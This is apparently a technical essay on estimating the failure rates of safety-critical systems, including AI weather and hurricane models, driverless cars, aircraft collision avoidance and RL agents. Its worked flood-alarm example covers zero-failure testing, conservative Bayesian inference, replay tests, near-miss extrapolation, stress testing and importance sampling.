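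In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini explain that they never set a fixed limit beyond which nobody can verify software, though other writers often credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Some people had also cited their argument to defend approving aircraft software without any demonstration of its failure rate, a conclusion Littlewood and Strigini rightly reject. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, a regulator can refuse it, accept it openly with limited confidence, or set a weaker target at first. Each of these is a decision about acceptable risk, and treating the target as met conceals that decision.

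### What earlier evidence can add

The valley's assessor will know something about the system before the first flood, such as how its engineers built and checked it. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The assessor first states a prior, which is how likely each value of p is, and then adjusts those probabilities as results arrive. In this calculation, 95% confidence means that, given the prior and the results, the probability that the system meets the limit is 95%. In the rule of three, it means instead that a system at or beyond the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

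A common choice is the uniform prior, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n successes, the assessor multiplies the probability of each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that value would have had so many successes. The average of p, which is the chance of failure on the next demand, is then

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 299 floods the chance is one in 301.

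The uniform prior assigns a 50% probability, before any test, to a flood alarm failing in more than half of all floods, which is a strange assumption for a prior that looks neutral. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object more generally to asking an assessor for a complete prior. Nobody has detailed beliefs about every possible value of p, so most of the prior will be invented, and the invented part strongly affects the answer when a test produces few or no failures.

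They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed by Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood, Bishop, Povyakalo and others. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then searches all priors that fit those beliefs and reports the result from the most pessimistic one.

Suppose the assessor is prepared to say just one thing, that there is a 50% probability that the system cannot fail on floods of the kind in the claim. The other 50% could lie anywhere. The most pessimistic arrangement puts all of it on a single failure probability, q. After n successes, the chance of failure on the next flood is

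½q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [½ + ½(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability that the system can fail, handles n floods anyway, and then fails. The denominator is the probability of n successes from either kind of system. The fraction is small when q is large, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed already, and when q is tiny, because the next failure would be so unlikely. It is largest at some value of q in between.

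To find it, write q as x ÷ n. When n is large, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e⁻ˣ, and the expression becomes

(1 ÷ n) × x ÷ (eˣ + 1)

The second part is largest when x is about 1.28, where it equals about 0.28. So the chance of failure on the next flood is at most about 0.28 ÷ n, whatever the other half of the prior looks like. After 299 floods, this limit is about one in 1,070, compared to one in 301 from the uniform prior. To bring the chance down to 1%, the assessor would need 28 floods instead of 98.

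Twenty-eight floods would still take 280 years in one valley, but less than a year across 299 valleys. However, they cannot replace the earlier 299 floods. A 1% chance of failure on the next flood is an average over systems that cannot fail and systems that may fail quite often, whereas the council asked for 95% confidence that p is no more than 1%. The most pessimistic prior for that target puts the doubtful half just above 1%, so the 50% belief reduces the number of floods needed only from 299 to 293. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst case for one measure to assess another, because the error always makes the system look better.

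A stronger prior belief reduces the evidence required by much more. With a 90% prior probability that the system cannot fail, supporting the council's claim takes 75 floods. With a 10% prior, it takes 512, more than under the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. They assign a prior probability to a car being 100 times safer than human drivers, then calculate how far it must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The distance is 69 million miles with a 90% prior and 476 million with a 10% prior. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies in between.

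The assessor needs a justification for starting at 50% or 90%. An assessor who started with a 95% belief that the system cannot fail would need no floods at all. The calculation would be correct, but it would give the town no new evidence about the system. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior belief must have a scientific foundation, and they show how hard it is to find one. Suppose a supplier's development method has succeeded in every one of n past projects. Starting from a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves one chance in 12 that this project fails. For a supplier with no past projects, the formula gives 50%, the same figure used above, but it comes entirely from the uniform prior.

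Zhao and colleagues suggest better sources, such as the fraction of similar systems that, after similar checks, turned out to have no dangerous faults over many years of use. An assessor could then reduce that figure to allow for weak data. They expect the strongest support for simple safety equipment that does not use machine learning, because engineers have established ways to verify it. In the valley, this might be a device that sounds the siren whenever an upstream gauge passes a fixed mark. Any substantial belief that a trained model cannot fail is much harder to defend. Without such evidence, 0.28 ÷ n is calculated correctly but depends on an unsupported number, and an assessor should use the rule of three instead.

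The method also helps little after a failure. A single missed flood proves that the system can fail, which removes the 50% belief and leaves no bound. A less absolute belief survives a failure but can then require much more testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has 43 deaths in testing, about as many as one would expect over 5 billion miles if it were 20% safer than human drivers. The RAND method needs about 5 billion miles to support that claim. Conservative inference, starting from a 90% belief that the cars were 100 times safer than people, needs 79 billion, because it uses only the beliefs that the assessor has stated.

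### How the calculation can mislead

All these formulas assume that testers draw trials at random from the operating conditions. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* that some conditions are easier to test than others. A supplier might run its trials in valleys with good roads and new gauges because its staff can reach those valleys.

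Kläs and colleagues offer a way to include this doubt in the calculation. The assessor estimates how often the system will face a situation outside the tested conditions and assumes that it will fail every time. Suppose one flood in 200 comes from an ice jam, and no flood in the test did. These floods use up half of the council's 1% allowance, so the test must show that the system's failure probability on the rest is no more than about 0.5%, which raises the number of floods needed from 299 to about 600. If ice jams caused one flood in 100, they would use up the whole allowance, and no number of ordinary floods would be enough. The estimate of how often such floods occur will usually depend on expert judgement, so even a long test does not make the result purely statistical.

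Strictly, the count of successes goes back to zero after each change to the software, because the formula assumes a single value of p. If the supplier retrains its model every year, 299 valleys will give each version about 30 floods, and even a perfect record will support a bound on p of only about 10%. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence, even after a repair, other than running the software for a long time without a failure.

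An assessor may have good reason to think that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is. For the car whose original claim was justified by 69 million miles of driving, the new version must drive a further 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% sure that the update made it no worse. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than twice the original test. Small doubts about an update greatly increase the testing required because nothing in the old version's record can resolve them.

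Failures can also go unnoticed. The flood system's log may show that it sent an alarm at 4 a.m. when the siren never sounded, or nobody may have recorded when the water reached the bridge. If the town's records would reveal only half of the failures, 598 floods with no recorded failure give the same confidence as 299 with perfect records. For image recognition, Kläs and colleagues count incorrect labels in the test data among the most pressing practical problems. If a human labeller overlooked a stop sign, the test will not count a miss when the software fails to detect it.

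Finally, the person running the test may stop when the results look good. Suppose a supplier plans to test its system on 299 floods and sees one failure. It consults the table, extends the test to 473 floods, sees a second failure, and extends it again to 628. Each number in the table is correct for a test whose length was set in advance, but the supplier has given itself three chances to pass. A system that fails in exactly 1% of floods would pass at one of those three points about 9% of the time, instead of 5%. Discarding failed tests and starting again is worse, because the same system has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 299-flood tests.

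Suppliers have a reason to do this. Morton and colleagues expect policymakers to decide when a system is safe enough to release, and manufacturers to choose tests that maximise their chance of showing that it is. Morton and colleagues' own method uses earlier results to plan each round of testing, including when to continue after an incident. Such Bayesian calculations can allow for early stopping because the updated belief depends on the results, not on the reason for stopping. However, they count every failure and still depend on the prior. An assessor given a record of 299 floods without a failure should ask for the test plan, the date the supplier wrote it, and the results of every test the supplier abandoned.

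## Using past events and near misses as evidence

The valley's council can't wait 3,000 years to observe 299 floods, but it has records of earlier floods, and the river rises without flooding several times a year. Both can serve as *stand-in events*, meaning past or more frequent events that an assessor uses as evidence about the rare one. Engineers can replay the records of an old flood through the system, or score it on the smaller rises each winter. Either method gives results within months, but each depends on an assumption that needs its own check.

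### Replaying past floods

Suppose the archive has usable records of 12 floods (an invented figure, like the valley's others). The engineers freeze the software, give it the gauge readings and weather forecast for each morning before a flood, and note whether and when it would have sounded the alarm. They do the same for several thousand ordinary days, because a system that sounded the alarm every morning would also predict all 12 floods. They then repeat each flood test with up to a third of the gauges switched off, because the council's claim also covers that condition.

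When an AI system is tested on a past event, its inputs must be the ones it would have had at the time, but archives often contain later corrections. Many AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, note that ERA5's estimate of the weather at noon uses observations from up to nine hours later. The data used to start ECMWF's live forecasts include observations from only up to three hours later. An AI model tested with ERA5 as its starting point therefore has an advantage it would not have in live use.

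Replay results are a guide to future performance only if future floods arise as past ones did, and a new dam or a changing climate could alter that. The system must also be able to forecast floods it has not been trained on. To check this, the engineers can retrain the system without one flood, test it on that flood, and repeat this for all 12. The test on the largest flood matters most, because the next serious flood may be larger than any in the archive. If the system does well only on floods in its training data, its good replay results came from memorisation.

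Even if the system succeeded in all 12 replays, the upper confidence bound on its probability of failure would be 22%, far above the council's 1%. Replay can more easily show that a system is bad than that it is good.

Google let hurricane forecasters run an AI model from Google DeepMind on past storms before the 2025 season, according to Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*. The model did well enough that the US National Hurricane Center considered its forecasts alongside those of other models during the season.

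### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers trained FourCastNet, a global weather model, without any samples in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above.

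The removal took out a quarter of the data, which alone might have harmed the model. The researchers therefore trained control versions after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping every strong storm. They tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The control versions did about as well as versions trained on everything. Both followed the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The versions trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, although pressures in the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, these versions predicted it would weaken. Someone planning an evacuation would have received a forecast of a much milder storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

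This failure did not show up in average scores. All three types of model had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and those trained without strong storms were about as good at predicting where cyclones would go. A buyer comparing those scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another. Testing on the held-out storms revealed the difference, and the control versions showed that it was caused by the missing examples of strong storms rather than by a smaller training set.

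The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean basin at a time. The model did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms than when it was trained without any strong tropical storms. With the strong Western Pacific storms removed, it matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13 storms tested there. Storms outside the tropics helped little, although the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms grow from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour. For the valley, this suggests that floods from other valleys are useful evidence when the same process causes them, and that an equal water level is not enough.

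Sun and colleagues tested one model, FourCastNet, on one kind of weather. They chose it partly because it takes little compute to train, and the experiment still required 25 training runs. They expect other models that learn in the same way to share the weakness, but they have not shown this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested existing AI models on weather outside the range of their training data. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They used 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020.

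Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based model, across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the previous record.

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred has a known flaw, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicts records constantly will do well, because its false alarms fall on days that the score leaves out. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and added measures that count false alarms, on which HRES still came out ahead. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a study that shares an author with the first, then compared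 HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. The results for heat were:

| Model | Heat records missed | Forecasts of a heat record that were false |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |

HRES missed the fewest record-breaking events but had the largest share of false alarms. It ranked first on a score that covered only days when a record was broken. At longer forecast ranges, it did worse than every AI model on a score that penalised a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither score would suit the valley's council, whose chosen threshold makes sense only if a missed flood is at least 90 times as bad as a false alarm. An assessor should decide how heavily to weight misses and false alarms before looking at a ranking.

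Biegert and colleagues found that the models had roughly the same information about extremes, and that most of the difference between them came from how readily each one forecast a record. Users can partly correct for this by changing the threshold at which they act, as the council can with its alarm.

These AI models each give a single forecast, usually close to the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths away extremes. Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that indicates how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared to 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based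 ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

The claim that AI models are worse at forecasting record heat therefore no longer holds for the best of them. But a record for one town in March may be ordinary weather in July or in a neighboring country, so the training data can still contain close precedents. Sun and colleagues set a harder test by removing such precedents from the training data. A good score on local records doesn't establish whether a newer model could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its data.

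### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

A live season avoids one weakness of replay, because forecasters publish their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In a preliminary analysis of 13 Atlantic storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's model had an average error of 165 nautical miles when predicting a storm's position five days ahead, compared to 360 for the main US physics-based model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*).

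The DeepMind model also helped with the strongest storm, Hurricane Melissa. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still in Category 1. They had never made such a forecast before, and they cited the model as a reason for their confidence. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that both the Center's science officer and Google nevertheless warned against judging a model by one storm.

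In 2026, DeepMind's hurricane model had the smallest position errors of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In early October it predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The National Hurricane Center closely followed the DeepMind forecast. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

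A model's good record on storm paths is only weak evidence that it can forecast storm strength. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and Sun and colleagues point out that those winds are not rare even when the cyclone is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the Google model also known as WeatherNext 2, gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 storms scored, but still tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak. The paper scored 41 of 53 storms and left out those for which the models had produced too few recognisable tracks, so a model could miss a storm entirely without getting a worse location score. It therefore reported detection separately, and FGN did better on that too.

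A model can also perform well on average but poorly on rare kinds of typhoon track. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on typhoons that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

Two seasons contain few of the most dangerous storms. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, according to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a summary of the Center's own review. Even a model that had forecast all three well would have the same record as the earthquake alarm with three correct warnings, so the upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%. Google has also released a newer version of its model since Melissa. Forecasters told KJZZ that they don't know why the model is right or wrong, which makes it harder to judge from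 past successes how it will handle an unusual storm. The Center still blends several AI and physics-based models.

### Rerunning an earthquake after the fix

After revising its Android earthquake alert algorithm, Google tested it on the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in 2023. During the earthquake, the original system had sent 469 alerts at the highest level and about half a million at a lower level meant for light shaking. The revised algorithm produced 10 million alerts at the highest level and 67 million at the lower one, the BBC reported.

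The rerun is useful evidence because it shows that the phones had recorded enough information for a large-scale warning and that the revision corrected the failure on this earthquake. A revision that failed the rerun would have been inadequate.

But the engineers knew the right answer while they were revising the algorithm, so they could keep adjusting it until the estimate was high enough. Some adjustments that would achieve this would be useless or harmful elsewhere. For example, adding three to every magnitude would have fixed the Turkish estimate but caused false alarms around the world. The rule of three assumes that the system could have failed each trial, so a success that the engineers worked towards can't count as one.

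An unseen earthquake is a better test because nobody has fitted the algorithm to it. Recordings of a second large earthquake, which struck the same region about nine hours after the first, could have provided such a test if Google had kept them from the engineers until the revision was finished, though two earthquakes in one region on one day are not fully independent. The revised system later succeeded on an unseen magnitude 6.2 earthquake, but that earthquake released only about 1/250 of the energy of the 7.8. The strongest available evidence would come from freezing the algorithm and replaying it on large earthquakes its developers had never used, from other regions, and on small ones to check for exaggerated estimates.

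### Learning from lesser events

Lesser events are useful because there are so many of them. On the figures that Morton and colleagues use, Americans have nearly 190 police-reported crashes for each fatal one, so a car company can collect data on them much faster. To estimate the fatal rate, it counts reported crashes and multiplies by the share that are fatal:

fatal crashes per mile = reported crashes per mile × share of reported crashes that are fatal

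A driverless car company can quickly measure how often its cars crash, but it usually has to estimate the share of crashes that kill someone from human drivers' crashes. If its cars crashed half as often as human drivers, but each crash was twice as likely to kill, the rate of deaths would be the same. The company can check the estimate by comparing the kinds of crash, including speed, direction of impact and who was hit. If its cars' crashes differ from human drivers' crashes, the estimate is unreliable.

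In the valley, the river might rise above two metres ten times a year without flooding. Engineers can compare the forecast and actual heights of these rises, which gives them 100 results in a decade. To use those results to judge flood forecasts, they have to assume that the model is about as accurate for floods as for smaller rises. They can test this by sorting the errors by size of rise. Suppose the forecasts are 10 centimetres too low when the river reaches two metres, and 30 centimetres too low when it reaches three. If that trend continued, the model would forecast about 3.7 metres for a 4.2-metre flood and no alarm would sound, even though the average error over the small rises would look harmless. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of trend in the AI weather models, so an assessor should look for it before relying on smaller events.

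### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. One of its main results is that, for many kinds of data, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold roughly follow a single family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. An analyst can fit such a curve to near misses and extend it to the point where a near miss would have been a collision. (Researchers have tried similar forecasts for harmful answers from language models.)

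Suppose a driverless shuttle crosses a busy junction. Engineers measure the time between the shuttle leaving a spot on the road and another vehicle reaching it. They call any gap under one second a near miss and define its severity as one minus the gap in seconds. A gap of 0.8 seconds has a severity of 0.2, and a severity of 1 means a collision. In a year they record 100 near misses, with an average severity of 0.1.

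The chance that a near miss has a severity above y is

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is positive, severe cases become rare slowly. When it is negative, severity has an upper limit. When it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and σ is the average severity. The chance that a near miss is a collision is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, which at 100 near misses a year means one collision in 220 years.

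The answer is extremely sensitive to the shape. The table keeps the average severity at 0.1 and changes only ξ:

| Shape ξ | Near misses per year with a gap under 0.7 seconds | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 | No collisions possible |
| −0.1 | 4.1 | 260 million years |
| 0 | 5.0 | 220 years |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 18 years |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 5 years |

With 100 near misses and a best estimate of zero, the usual 95% range for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so every row in the table is compatible with the data. A shuttle that collides every five years would have only about six near misses a year with a gap under 0.7 seconds, compared with about three for a shuttle that can never collide. With 10,000 near misses, the range for ξ would be narrow enough to put the time between collisions at roughly 110 to 550 years. The engineers could collect that many near misses in a year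 from 100 similar junctions.

Even with more data, estimating collision rates from near misses requires assuming that collisions are severe cases of the same process. If most of these near misses occur because the shuttle brakes slightly late, but collisions occur because its cameras fail to detect a motorcycle at all, a curve fitted to the near misses can't be used to estimate how often those detection failures happen.

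The engineers can test part of the extrapolation. They can fit the curve to the milder near misses and see whether it predicts the number of severe ones. They can also change the one-second threshold and see whether the forecast stays about the same, and forecast minor collisions and compare the result with repair records. If the forecast fails any of these checks, they should not use it for fatal collisions. If it passes them all, the checks support it only for collisions with the same causes.

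### How stand-ins mislead

Developers can easily overuse the few past events available. Suppose a supplier develops 20 versions of a flood model, each of which catches 80% of floods, and tests them all on the same 12 floods. If their errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one version will catch all 12. The supplier can then present that version with a perfect record, although it is no better than the others. Anderson and colleagues, at four US national laboratories, warn about this kind of leakage. They add that cross-validation, in which developers hold out each part of a small dataset in turn, doesn't overcome the shortage of representative cases.

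One remedy is for someone outside the development team to withhold all the data from several floods until the final test. Withholding only some hours of a flood isn't enough, because the hours are so alike that training a model on some of them is nearly the same as training it on all of them. Once the developers have seen the test results, those floods count as development data.

A large dataset may also contain few distinct events. A single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points for days, so the 162,751 heat records of 2020 are not all separate trials. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted one event many times. They repeated the analysis with only the largest record per month at each point, which reduced the repetition over time but not between neighbouring places. An assessor should count the separate weather events, as with valleys flooded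 by a single storm.

When there are few outcomes to test a model against, developers may try to show that it is right for the right reasons. Anderson and colleagues describe such a check on software that classifies spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Experts expected the software to rely on vertical stripes, and a map of the areas that most influenced its answer did sometimes show them. But the researchers found that the underlying model, trained on everyday photographs, had classified those spectrograms as "curtains". A plausible explanation of a model's answer is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on a real event.

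Lesser events may also leave out the causes that matter most. If every flood in the valley's archive came from heavy rain, neither replay nor the winter rises would show how the system handles a flood caused by an ice jam. Records from a colder valley could help if its river behaves similarly. Without such records, the engineers would have to simulate an ice jam.

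## Finding failures in simulation and estimating their probability

Ice can block the river below the valley town, backing water up into the streets while the upstream gauges give normal winter readings. To test the warning system on such floods, engineers can connect it to a computer model of the river and run the model many times, varying where and how fast the ice forms.

Suppose that in one simulated run the town floods and no alarm sounds. The engineers have found a failure and can repair it, perhaps by adding a gauge below the bridge. They still don't know whether the system meets the council's limit, because that kind of jam might cause one flood in 50 or one in a million. Estimating how often failures occur is a separate task from finding one, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure in proportion to its likelihood.

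A search can also look for the most likely failure instead of any failure. The slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) list this as a separate goal. Likelihood matters because nearly any system can fail with enough bad luck. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, when no driver, human or machine, could avoid it.

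### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe a way to search for the most likely path to a failure in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that the FAA was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

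The search algorithm can't alter the collision-avoidance software. It alters the environment, which in these tests meant how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. A search for two aircraft goes like this:

1. The simulator picks starting positions from a statistical model of American air traffic, favouring those likely to bring the aircraft close together.
2. At each simulated second, the search algorithm selects the pilots' next turns, climbs and changes of speed. The traffic model supplies the probability of each.
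3. The collision-avoidance software responds to the new positions, and the simulated pilots obey it after a few seconds.
4. If the encounter ends in a near collision, the algorithm receives a reward. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, so a close pass scores better than a wide one.
5. The algorithm also loses points for every improbable manoeuvre.
6. It repeats the encounter 2,000 times, returning to promising openings and trying new continuations.

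The penalty in step 5 uses logarithms, so adding the points is the same as multiplying the probabilities. A path with two manoeuvres that each have a one in ten chance has a probability of one in 100, and its base-ten logarithms (−1 and −1) add up to −2. A path with one sudden dive that has a one in 10,000 chance scores −4. If both paths end in a near collision, the first has the higher total.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues had to test it without seeing its internal workings. Such "black-box" testing is common, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods for it. Lee and colleagues had the algorithm select the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the manoeuvres. The algorithm could return to any moment of an encounter by replaying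 the same seeds, then choose different seeds from that point on.

The algorithm found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

The algorithm steered those encounters towards near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate simulation of nearly six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one in 5,700, compared with one in 4,600 for TCAS.

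The search was valuable for the kinds of failure it revealed. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the software had issued its advice but before the pilots reacted, so the pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages from one another. The software then gave them all the same climb rate to follow, and they closed in without separating. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

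Other failures could not be fixed without drawbacks. For example, two aircraft might be flying level at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in case this happened, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts. The valley's council faces the same trade-off in choosing its threshold.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Among 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions, from 10 of those positions. In the reverse search, they found 39, from 22 positions. ACAS X is safer overall, but it alerts later, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. An assessor can use the same kind of comparison after a software update to look for failures that the old version did not have.

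A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the algorithm may have failed to find one.

Even a successful search provides little information about the overall failure rate. Suppose the likeliest path to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths each have a probability of one in ten billion. The total probability of a crash is then about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the probability of the likeliest path.

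### Testing agents that fail rarely

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much harder it is to estimate a failure rate than to find a failure. They trained AI agents on two simulated tasks, driving a car around a track and keeping a humanoid body upright. After training on 300,000 attempts, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. If the researchers had then tested it on another 300,000 random attempts, they would have had about a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

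Each attempt either ended in a fall or did not, so the search could not be guided by a measure of how close the agent came to failing, like the distance between two aircraft. The researchers used the training record instead, since earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. They trained a neural network on that record to predict which starting positions were dangerous. To find a failure, they drew many random positions, tested the one predicted to be most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. To estimate the failure probability, they tested dangerous positions more often and corrected the estimate to account for this.

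| Task | Attempts with random testing | Attempts with guided testing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one crash of the car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Finding one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the car's crash probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimating the humanoid's fall probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. The last two give the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value.

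Guidance helped far less with estimating the probability of failure than with finding failures. A search succeeds if the network identifies a single weakness, but an estimate comes out too low if the network misses any weakness that accounts for a large share of the failures.

Guided estimates also helped testers choose between agents. In random testing of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the testers could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

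The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. Training may remove old weaknesses but leave the agent with new ones. Uesato and colleagues saw this when they tried a simpler search that retried every position from which an agent had fallen during training. The search found no failures for one humanoid, although that agent could still fall from other positions.

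### Importance sampling

Plain simulation draws cases at random from the operating conditions and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p, the typical error of an estimate from n runs, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

For a 10% error, n must be about 100 ÷ p. If the system fails in 1% of floods, the valley's engineers would need about 9,900 simulated floods. At a minute each, these would take a week, so the engineers would need no special method. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, they would need about 100 million runs, which would take 190 years. (The zero-failure test needs only about 3 million, but it gives a bound instead of an estimate.)

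*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulation runs needed by drawing test cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each result to reflect how likely the case really is. In an invented example, a delivery drone lands on a narrow platform in a crosswind that follows a bell curve with an average of zero. The drone crashes if the wind from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens in about 1.02 landings per million. Plain simulation would need 98 million landings to estimate that probability with a 10% error.

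The testers instead draw winds from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so about half of the simulated landings end in a crash. They weight each crash by dividing the real likelihood of its wind, x, by the likelihood of that wind in the test:

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) ÷ e^(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x)

A crash in a wind of 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a crash, and one in a wind of 5.75 as about 1/9,200,000. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of landings, including the safe ones. It is correct on average because if the test makes a wind 1,000 times as common as it really is, each crash in that wind counts as 1/1,000 of a crash.

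The number of landings needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. A safe landing scores zero and a crash scores its weight. The average of the squared scores is

e^(4.75²) × (chance of exceeding 9.5 standard deviations) ≈ 6.60 × 10⁻¹²

The square of the crash probability is about 1.03 × 10⁻¹². For a 10% error, the number of landings is therefore

(6.60 ÷ 1.03 − 1) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 540

The testers get the same precision from 540 landings as from 98 million.

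### How importance sampling can miss failures

Suppose that an equally strong wind from the right also makes the drone crash. The true crash probability doubles to 2.03 in a million. The testers, who don't know this, still draw winds of around 4.75 from the left. The chance that any one draw is a wind of 4.75 or more from the right is about one in 10²¹, so none of the 540 landings will include one. The testers report 1.02 crashes per million with an error of 10%, as before.

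The estimate is still correct on average, but this is useless in practice because it relies on extremely rare samples. The test would include a crash from the right about once in 10²¹ landings, with a weight of around 10¹⁵.

| Centre of the simulated winds | Landings for a reported error of 10% | Crashes reported per million landings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in reality | 49 million | 2.03 |
| 4.75 from the left | 540 | 1.02 |
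| 4.75 from the left for half the landings, 4.75 from the right for the rest | 540 | 2.03 |

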